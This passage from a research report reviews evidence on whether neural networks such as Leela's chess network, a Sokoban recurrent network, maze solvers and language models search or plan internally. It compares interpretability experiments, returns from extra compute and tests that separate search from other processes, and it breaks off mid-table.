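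The critic tested this on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems, the critic kept the 1,895 that Stockfish could verify and that had exactly one winning move. Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved longer mates more often than short ones, although longer mates should be harder for a player that finds moves by calculation. Its predicted chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved and 30% in those it did not, whereas a player who has seen a forced mate should be close to 100%. When the winning side was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to almost zero even though the network had picked the winning move.

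Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard for the test. Leela may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without having calculated why it won. He had avoided this in his own selection by removing puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. The critic objected that such a selection is itself adversarial.

The result about depth is the weaker part of the rebuttal. The critic's own explanation was that composers give short mates more surprising first moves, so depth was mixed up with how natural the solution looked. On ordinary puzzles, the 2026 network of Monroe and his colleagues showed the opposite trend, with accuracy falling steadily from mates in one to mates in five.

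The predicted winning chances are harder to dismiss. Suppose the network is certain of winning whenever it has found the mate, and otherwise predicts 30%, as it does in the mates it fails to solve. An average of 40% in the solved mates would mean that it had found the mate in about one in seven. This is a crude estimate, since the solved and unsolved problems differ in other ways, but neither side would be surprised by it. The critic accepted that the network might mix patterns with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

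The disagreement is also partly about definitions. This report counts a network as looking ahead if it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, even if a pattern makes it do so. Whether the network can do this in positions unlike those it trained on is a separate question, and its results on the composed problems suggest that it does so badly.

### Solutions that the network drops

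The look-ahead Jenner and his co-authors found does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek switched off the later layers of Leela's network and fed the activations to the component that turns them into move preferences. This showed which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They then had the resulting players compete in a tournament.

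The player that used only the encoded input was rated 351. The rating was 993 after six layers, 1,117 after twelve, and 2,268 after all fifteen. These ratings are the closest a single pass comes to a returns curve, and more than half of the rise comes in the last three layers. Those layers might do most of the useful computation, or they might convert earlier results into a form that the output can use.

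The method revealed puzzles where a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and his co-authors used the earlier study's selection rules, but kept these "forgotten" puzzles instead of the solved ones. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In each forgotten puzzle, the network gave at least a 50% probability to every later winning move once the earlier ones had been played.

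The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions. Patching gave the same pattern, though with smaller effects, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

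The late layers appear to favour cautious moves. Sandmann and his co-authors measured which features of a position are improved by each layer's preferred moves, and found that the last layers' preferred moves tend to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Using ordinary game positions, they estimated the direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. Shifting the activations in random directions recovered far fewer.

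This is strong evidence that caution was blocking the solutions, but weaker evidence that look-ahead had produced them, because bold moves are often right in puzzles and the intervention makes them more likely everywhere. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the intervention also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved, but it made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. Cutting the connection in layer 12 was the more direct test. Where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the final layer, the cut displaced that move from first place in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, the solution either reached the output by another route or did not depend on look-ahead.

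They also restored Leela's tree search and measured how often the engine played the right first move. With a budget of one node the engine does no search, so by definition it starts at 0% on forgotten puzzles and 100% on solved ones. The middle row uses move preferences read out before the final layer.

| Puzzles | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, normal network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
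| Forgotten, without the final layer's preferences | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved, normal network | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The same engine, running the same search, therefore has a steep returns curve on one set of puzzles and a flat one on the other. The steep curve does not show that the network lacked the solution before the search began, since a middle layer had already ranked it first.

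### Planning the end of a sentence

If a language model writes no reasoning, any plan for the end of a sentence has to exist in its activations while it is still choosing the beginning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and that representation must also shape the text leading up to the word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so choosing "an" instead of "a" requires some information about the next word.

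The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and it contained features (small, interpretable components of its activations) that represented "accountant" and raised the probability of "an". Switching these features off made the model less accurate on the "an" cases. In models that had failed on those cases, raising the features to five times their usual strength drastically improved accuracy. Smaller models sometimes represented the later word without using it. For example, they could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

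In rhyming couplets, the models planned little more than one word ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. But the words leading up to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had. The models mostly wrote the line first and chose a rhyme at the end. In an earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did build the line towards the rhyming word.

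Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models have the rhyme ready at the line break, before the second line starts. Probes could read information about the rhyme there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But when they patched in line-break activations from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. With only five pairs of prompts, the confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The same patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

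A probe can therefore read information that the model doesn't use. The case for look-ahead in Leela would have been much weaker if Jenner and his co-authors had reported only their 92% probe accuracy.

None of these language models has been shown to search within a forward pass. The experiments found that the models represent one later word or rhyme, but not that they compare several.

### How much fits without written reasoning

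A model can take only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call this limit opaque serial depth and define it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds rule out longer computations without such steps, but a model may use only a small part of the depth it has.

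Training a model to answer without writing out its steps does not raise this limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes this point about methods like that of Deng and his co-authors, who gradually deleted the reasoning from their training data. The resulting model still answers in one pass, so it has the same limit as any other model that writes no chain of thought.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests current models without letting them write out their reasoning, using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks the model gets right half the time. According to the group's summary, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. For models that can write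 out their reasoning, the length of tasks they can complete has doubled every few months.

A task that takes a person three minutes may take a model fewer internal steps than that time suggests, because the model may already know something the person has to work out. A test in which each fact points to the next measures consecutive steps more directly. On this test, the best models reliably followed chains of five or six links. Following a chain requires serial computation but not search, because it involves no choice between alternatives.

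Measurements like these also depend on how strictly the experimenters limit the output. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared models that could write up to 2,048 tokens with models limited to short answers, 32 tokens in some tests. The models limited to short answers scored 68 to 95% on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science. But 32 tokens take 32 forward passes, so even a short answer leaves some room for reasoning.

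An experimenter can add compute without written reasoning by making the prompt longer. Gould and colleagues did this by repeating the question before the model answered, which gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers between the question and the answer. On a test of causal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.7% normally. It gained nothing from up to five repeats, 12 percentage points from ten, and 20 from fifty. The older Opus 4.1 gained 11 points from two repeats and lost 8.5 with fifty. GPT-5.4 showed no clear gain at any number, and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

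## When a Sokoban network improves with extra steps, is it searching?

Researchers can run a recurrent network, unlike a single-pass one, for extra steps and compare the returns with what happens inside it. For one that plays Sokoban, they have measured the gain from extra steps, read plans out of its activations and worked out much of its algorithm from its weights. This work is probably the most thorough test of whether rising returns come from search.

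### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A push can also block the only corridor to another box. The levels in these experiments are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets.

Guez and colleagues designed the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It keeps a list of numbers for every square of the grid and carries these lists from one move to the next. Each layer updates a square's list using the square itself, its eight neighbours and a summary of the whole board. Most of the research uses the version with three layers run three times per move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick.

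The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every move. Its designers gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure.

### What the extra steps change

Guez and his co-authors gave five trained networks up to ten thinking steps (extra computation before the first move) on 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the networks solved about 5% more of them. A plain recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the grid, did not improve. So a network that can run for longer does not necessarily benefit from it.

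The choice of levels affects the size of the gain. To build the medium set, the researchers kept only levels that a small version of the network had failed to solve in ten attempts while its memory was erased before every move. This favours levels where carrying computation over from one move to the next helps. On ordinary levels the full network has almost no room to improve, since it already solves 99% of them.

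When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own network, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but beyond 16 steps the success rate fell slightly. About a fifth of the levels were still unsolved, so there were harder problems left to solve when the gains stopped.

The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. In levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it ran without them. With six thinking steps, it stopped making this mistake.

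The network also takes extra time without being forced to. In some levels it walks in a cycle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and his co-authors recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they made the network wait for as many steps as the cycle it was about to start, it then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. As the waiting penalty shrank, waiting replaced more of the cycling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

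This pacing makes the returns curve harder to interpret, because a network that already takes the time it needs will gain less from forced steps. On hard levels, the gain grew and then levelled off. On medium levels, it shrank late in training, possibly because the network had become better at judging when to think, as Taufeeque and his co-authors speculate. A shrinking gain may therefore mean that the network is planning without forced steps, rather than planning less.

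### Is it just a deeper network?

The network might instead use the extra steps like additional layers, extracting better features of the current position without considering future moves. For example, a box against a wall is lost if there is no target along that wall and no gap that lets the player push it away. To mark all the squares where a box would be lost, a network has to pass information along walls and around corners, which takes many layers. It could keep improving this map during the extra steps, and so avoid more of the pushes that lose a box, without representing any routes.

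Comparing the scores of different networks doesn't settle this. Taufeeque and his co-authors also trained a ResNet, a 27-layer network without memory that has more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent network. After the same amount of training, the ResNet solved 59% of the medium levels and the recurrent network solved 77%. Depth per move cannot explain the difference, because the ResNet has three times as many layers per move. But the recurrent network carries its results forward and has run 36 layers in sequence by its fourth move, so its greater total depth could still explain its higher score.

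Repeating the same layers is also not essential. Guez and his co-authors trained a version with nine different layers that ran once per move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, against 91.5% for the version with three layers run three times.

A deeper network could also use its layers to plan. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet trained on Sokoban does so. Showing that extra steps work like extra layers would therefore not rule out planning. Finding out whether those layers compute features of the present board or future moves requires looking at the activations.

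### Plans inside the network

Bush and his co-authors trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". Each probe read only the network's activations for that square and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better than similar ones that read the board directly.

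Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque et al. trained similar probes on levels from the hard set and could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 moves in advance.

These routes change during the extra steps, which we would have no particular reason to expect if the steps only improved the network's description of the present board. Bush and his co-authors kept the network stationary for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks on each. Over those ticks, the routes increasingly matched the network's later behaviour. Taufeeque and his co-authors found that the routes also grew longer, and that they improved by about 1 percentage point per step during the voluntary cycles, compared with 0.6 at the same stage of other levels.

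These results leave open whether the network uses the routes. To test this, Bush and his co-authors built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They altered the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route, and added the direction representing the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

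| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | Same, random directions | Box takes the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random interventions varied a lot from one set of directions to the next, so the layer 1 result for boxes is weaker than it looks. In the other cases, the network clearly acts on the routes. Bush et al. used simple handmade levels, but Taufeeque et al. ran similar tests on about 24,000 situations from difficult levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases. The rate was 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not ruin the level. The network often resisted pushes that would have trapped a box.

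Bush and his co-authors also saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies with more readable plans gained more from five thinking steps. This fits the idea that the plans produce the gain, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions because almost everything about a network improves early in training.

The interventions and the changes during extra ticks are good evidence against the claim that the extra steps only refine features of the present board. They show that the network uses the extra steps to build routes that it then follows, which is look-ahead but not yet search.

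### Does it compare plans?

Bush and his co-authors visualised the routes tick by tick and saw them grow forward from boxes, backward from targets, and in several places at once. They compared this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

They also saw the network change its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down into a corridor and along it to the nearest target. This route was the shortest but impossible, because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from getting behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it. In other levels, the network changed which box it would send to which target.

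The researchers take these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them from handmade levels designed to make the plans easy to see. A learned rule that erases a route wherever it meets a certain arrangement of walls would produce revisions that look much the same.

Taufeeque and his co-authors saw similar revisions in 2024 but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value. They found no sign of two complete plans existing at the same time and could not train a probe to read a plan's value.

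They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that expands one position at a time, starting with those that seem closest to a solution. If the network searched in the same way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions. They found no such correlation. They acknowledged that the network might search with a different heuristic, and that the rest of their evidence fitted both search and using heuristics to gradually refine one plan.

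### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network from the 2024 paper and read its plans directly from individual numbers, without probes. At the end of a tick, the network stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each layer. The numbers at the same position in every square's list form a channel. In many channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, such as right. Other channels indicate which direction the player will move from a square.

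Fifty-nine channels were classified as holding parts of paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

They then examined the weights that connect the channels and described how the network constructs a route:

1. The first weights to process the board mark a few squares next to each box and each target, which start short segments of path.
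2. Other weights extend the segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weights that continue a segment in a straight line are stronger than weights that turn it, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a segment from growing into them. The same weights that extend a path also carry the negative numbers back along it and erase its last few squares, so that another path can take over.
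4. Where the segments for one box point in different directions, the channels for the different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

They tested the last step on a level where a box had two equally good routes to its target, down then right or right then down. Both routes were visible after the first tick, with almost equal strength, but within a few ticks the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

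This is much stronger evidence of comparison than the plan revisions are, because both routes are present at once and the experimenters could switch off the mechanism that chooses between them. The experimenters also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Is this enough to call it search?

The 2024 definition requires several plans, an evaluation of their predicted outcomes, and a choice of the best. The network meets the first and last requirements when it picks a route for a box.

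Its evaluation is cruder. Targets make the numbers along a path rise and obstacles make them fall. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function, an estimate of how much future reward an action will bring. But the numbers don't depend on a path's length, although training penalised every move. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer route. When two routes tie, a bias in the weights determines which one it takes.

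Some ordinary search algorithms choose whichever route connects first, though this may not look like evaluation. Breadth-first search, for example, extends all routes from the start at the same speed and returns the first to reach the goal, without calculating a score. If breadth-first search counts as search, there is no good reason to exclude a network that grows routes from both ends, removes the blocked ones and keeps the one that connects first. The evidence is strong enough to say that the network searches when it chooses a single box's route.

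It is less clear whether the network searches over a whole level. Much of the difficulty of Sokoban is deciding which box to move first and which target each box should go to. The network can store an order of pushes. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate channels hold the later push until the earlier one is finished. But storing an order does not require comparing it with other orders. The best evidence that the network makes such comparisons is still Bush and his co-authors' examples of boxes switching targets. Taufeeque and his co-authors could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering.

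They nevertheless claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that it shows such agents exist. The claim is reasonable if choosing routes by this rough value is enough to count as such reasoning. Someone who thinks such reasoning requires comparing complete solutions to a level would want more evidence.

### Why extra steps help this network

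The mechanism explains why extra steps help the network, and why they help most on levels with long solutions. The weights extend a path by only a few squares per tick. If each end grew by two squares per tick, the two ends of a 12-square route would meet after three ticks, in time for the network's first move. The ends of a 30-square route would take eight ticks to meet, so the network would make two moves before it had a complete route, and either of them could be a push it can't undo. Three thinking steps would give it time to complete the route before moving.

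It also offers an explanation for the missing correlation with A*. A* examines alternatives one at a time, so the number of positions it expands depends heavily on how many alternatives it has to examine. The network extends all its paths at once, so the time it needs should depend more on how long the paths are than on how many there are. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence against search, because it counts only against a search that works like A*.

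On some levels, extra steps don't help the same network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could play on larger boards, and tested it on levels with one long zigzag path. It solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. It may have failed because long paths fade before they are complete. In the 2025 study, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths and let the network solve a 40 by 40 level. If that explanation is right, the network built its routes in the same way above and below the size limit, but extra time stopped helping once the routes became too long to maintain.

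On this account, the network spends most of its time extending paths. Choosing between two routes takes only a few ticks, and a network that extended a single path from each box, without comparing alternatives, would still need more ticks for longer levels. It would probably show a similar gain from six thinking steps, and some other recurrent networks also improve with more iterations. Researchers did find that this network compares routes, but they found this by examining its weights and could not have inferred it from the gain from extra steps.

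## What besides search makes performance rise, and how can the two be told apart?

Extra steps helped the Sokoban network mainly because long routes take many steps to build. Other processes also perform better with more time, for reasons that have little to do with choosing between courses of action.

### Calculating step by step

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products, ignoring the additions. Suppose a machine does one product per step, and a test has equal numbers of problems at each length from one to ten digits. With a limit of 1 step per problem, the machine solves 10% of the test. It solves 20% with 4 steps, 50% with 25 and all of it with 100. Extra time improves its score a lot, even though it follows one fixed procedure without trying alternatives.

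Neural networks can learn such recipes. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on prefix sums. For each position in a string of ones and zeros, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 0, 1 the answer is odd, odd, odd, even. After training on 32-bit strings with about ten iterations, the networks solved 25 to 35% of 40-bit strings with that many iterations, but more than 90% when run for more iterations. Ordinary networks, which can't repeat their layers, never got above 53%, even with 528 layers.

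*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) extended this to 512-bit strings. Its best networks, which also trained on 32 bits, solved more than 97% of these after about 200 iterations. They needed so many because each iteration has five layers, and each layer can pass information along by at most one position, so the first bit cannot affect the last answer until about iteration 100. A network that stops after 50 iterations can do no better than chance on the later answers. The returns curve therefore starts near zero, climbs and levels off, much like the curves for Hex programs.

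Earlier versions of these networks got worse if they ran for too long, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. They mostly fixed this by giving the network the problem again at every iteration. So a falling curve isn't evidence of search either, although search can also produce one.

A serial procedure can solve many mazes without search. In dead-end filling, the solver fills in every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the finish. Filling a square can turn its neighbour into a dead end, which the solver fills next. In a maze without loops, this eventually leaves only the route from start to finish. Larger mazes have longer blind alleys and need more rounds, but the solver never proposes or compares routes.

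In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues found that one of Bansal's networks behaves almost exactly like dead-end filling. Trained on 9 by 9 mazes, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when given 3,000 iterations. Across 143,000 mazes of various kinds, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time, including cases where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. Taking its returns curve as evidence of search would probably have been a mistake.

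### Averaging and weighing evidence

Extra compute can also make an estimate more precise. To estimate π, a program can pick random points in a square, find the fraction that fall inside the quarter circle that fits in it, and multiply by four. The standard error is about 1.64/√n for n points, which is 0.16 for 100 points and 0.016 for 10,000. Each extra digit of precision takes a hundred times as much compute. The program averages all its samples rather than picking the best one.

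Older MCTS programs, which judged moves by playing random games, also improved by estimating values more precisely. Suppose a program compares two moves that win 55% and 50% of random games. With 100 games per move, it picks the better one about 76% of the time, with 400 about 92%, and with 1,600 more than 99%. The program is searching by the definition used here, since it compares two moves by their outcomes. But all the extra compute goes into refining its estimates of the same two moves, so even a search program's gain may come from something other than search.

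Psychologists have long studied a related process in quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In their drift-diffusion model, the observer adds up noisy evidence over time. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives its equation as

dX = μ dt + σ dW.

X is the evidence so far, and a positive X favours the first answer. μ is the average strength of the evidence, and σ dW is random noise. After time T, X has a mean of μT and a standard deviation of σ√T. If the first answer is right and the observer has to respond at that moment, the chance of a correct response is

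P = Φ((μ/σ)√T),

where Φ is the distribution function of the normal distribution. Researchers often set σ to 1, which makes μ a signal-to-noise ratio, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains. With a signal of 0.5, accuracy is 69% at time 1, 84% at time 4 and 98% at time 16. It is 55% at time 1/16 and almost 100% at time 64, so on a logarithmic time axis this curve is S-shaped too.

The observer weighs two answers against each other, but this differs from search, which compares courses of action. Both answers are hypotheses available from the start, and the observer doesn't predict what would happen after choosing either.

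The formula holds only when the experimenter sets the time. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* distinguishes this case from free response, in which observers answer once the evidence reaches a threshold. They take longer when the evidence is weak, so their slower answers can be less accurate, as with the chess players who chose how long to think.

### What thinking adds in language models

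Two studies from 2026 suggest that some of the gain from written reasoning comes from combining evidence better. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a game with four buttons. One button shows red on 90% of presses and the others on 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is biased.

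Combining the evidence is a fixed calculation. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Three reds from button A raise the probability that A is biased from 25% to 66%, and a green on the fourth press cuts it to 28%.

A perfect player wins 67.8% of these games, and people won about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. In eight models they tested at low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from uninformative buttons by only 3.0. At high effort, the models also came closer to giving early and late evidence equal weight.

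Longer reasoning helped least with choosing which button to press, the part of the game that most resembles planning. One model, gpt-oss-20b, even wrote more when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer. But the best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, so search can't help much in this game. The results show that reasoning can improve a model without search, but they don't rule out search in other tasks.

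In an even simpler task, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026, *Counting on Thinking*) showed models one letter at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When seven models answered directly, they relied mostly on the last few letters and did about as well as guessing. With thinking, they gave nearly equal weight to every letter and did much better. In the transcripts Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters and wrote out running counts.

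The length of the reasoning helps identify the process. An observer who gathers noisy evidence up to a threshold should need much more time when the two counts are close. The models' reasoning did get somewhat longer when the counts were closer, but it grew far more with the number of letters, as it would for someone counting a list again. The extra compute therefore seems to have gone mostly into a serial procedure. All seven models were fairly small, and the transcripts were chosen as illustrations, so this may not hold for the strongest models.

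Judgements of likelihood look more like accumulating evidence. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of thought for questions on which people's answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. Models considered alternative scenarios in 90 of 100 chains sampled from several models. They were comparing ways the world might be to judge how likely something was, rather than choosing between plans.

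Some of this work may not need written reasoning. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the best models that decide in a single forward pass are as accurate as language models that think first. They do best when the evidence is in the input, and trail by three to six percentage points in medicine, finance and law. So if a model gains from thinking on a task where the evidence is in the input, that may only mean its training hasn't yet taught it to combine the evidence in one pass.

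### Tests that separate the processes

These processes can all produce similar returns curves, but they differ in how much time they need and in the answer they give if stopped early.

| Process | What mainly determines the time it needs | What it holds when interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Serial procedure | number of steps | part of the answer |
| Estimation | precision required | a rough version of the answer |
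| Accumulation | weakness of the evidence | a leaning towards one answer |
| Search | number of options and depth | the best candidate so far |

One test for search is to vary the number of options and the depth separately. With three options at each of four moves, an exhaustive search examines 81 lines. A fourth option at each move raises this to 256, and a fifth move instead raises it to 243. A procedure that follows a single line takes four steps with either three or four options, and five steps with the fifth move. If a system slows down sharply when it gets more options, it is probably comparing them somehow.

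The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence, because the Sokoban network extends all its routes at once, so extra routes may add little time, and a well-guided search may ignore most of the added options. The two quantities are also hard to vary separately. In the composed chess problems that a critic tried on Leela, shorter mates tended to have more surprising first moves.

One test is to compare the time a network uses with the time a reference procedure uses. A mismatch, like the one between the Sokoban network and A*, is evidence only against a search that works like the reference. The test works better if the references include procedures that don't search, and if it compares mistakes as well as times. Many methods solve a maze correctly, but few leave the same loop in a wrong answer, so Knutson and colleagues learned a lot from the maze network's errors.

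One way to tell the two apart is to interrupt the process. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at their networks' answers after every iteration. In prefix sums, the early positions settled first and the last ones at the end, as they would for a person working along the string. Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit of the input after the network had finished. The network corrected its answer, and it needed less time the closer the bit was to the end of the string. A serial procedure would behave this way, since a flipped bit changes only the answers from that position onwards.

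Results from chess and mazes are harder to interpret. In one chess puzzle, the network first gave some weight to a queen check and several rook moves, then settled on one rook move. This could be a search discarding candidates, or preferences becoming sharper. In one maze, the network showed two routes halfway through its computation and later dropped one. Dead-end filling would also leave two routes until it finished filling the wrong one.

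Interrupting a language model can test whether extra reasoning changes its answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simplified model in which a language model picks a hypothesis at the start and then mostly writes text consistent with it. If that is right, a model stopped early should usually give the same answer as one allowed to finish, and the extra text would mainly raise its confidence. A model that searches should sometimes switch to a better candidate, though one that only accumulates evidence may also switch when the evidence turns.

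One test for search is to change the goal or the rules. Knutson and colleagues added loops to their mazes, so that some had more than one route. Accuracy dropped sharply, and running the network for more than 30 iterations no longer helped. A search for the shortest route would have coped with loops and used the extra time to compare routes. The network also failed on some mazes that dead-end filling would have solved. Its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have more than one open neighbour, so it had learned only an approximation of dead-end filling.

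Training new networks on a few mazes with loops made them much more accurate overall but worse at larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not identify what procedure these networks had learned.

### Changing the rules of chess

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the most extensive tests of this kind on a searchless chess network in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They removed from its training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, or with two bishops on same-coloured squares.

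The network found Stockfish's first choice in 67.7% of puzzles that contained such positions, against 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. It did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

They then entered it in three tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, one each in ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the back rank. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The ratings average zero within each variant.

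| Variant | Legal moves | Tournament rating | Place out of six | Rating on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 88 | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | −110 | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | −350 | 6th | 1178 |

The network was 115 points ahead of Stockfish at level 2 in ordinary chess and 124 points behind it in Chess960. It could still move the pieces correctly, so it had become worse at choosing between legal moves. As before, either stored heuristics or a built-in search with poor evaluations could explain this. Its 239-point drop is much larger than the 78 points that Ruoss and his co-authors' network lost against Stockfish at level 10, so one network's result may not apply to another of the same size.

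On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, the network was about as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. Tests like this need an opponent that the change doesn't affect.

Horde also shows a limit of changing the goal. The researchers had to replace Stockfish with a version adapted to chess variants, because the ordinary program aims for checkmate and cannot play against a side without a king. Stockfish searches, but its goal is part of its code. A system can therefore fail at a new goal because it cannot represent that goal, whether or not it searches. Changing the position or the obstacles while keeping the same goal is a fairer test.

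Because this network runs once per move, these tests measured how well its skill transfers but didn't measure whether its gains from extra compute also transfer. The maze experiments come closer to testing this, since Knutson and colleagues could change the rules and then vary the number of iterations.

### How much a returns curve should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a returns curve is worth as evidence. The odds that a system searches, after seeing its curve, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

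P(curve if it searches) / P(curve if it does not).

Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that a system is searching and classifies each performance curve as rising or flat. The likelihoods in the table are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Assumption | Searchers that rise | Non-searchers that rise | Chance of search after a rising curve | Chance of search after a flat curve |
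|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves nearly always reveal search | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
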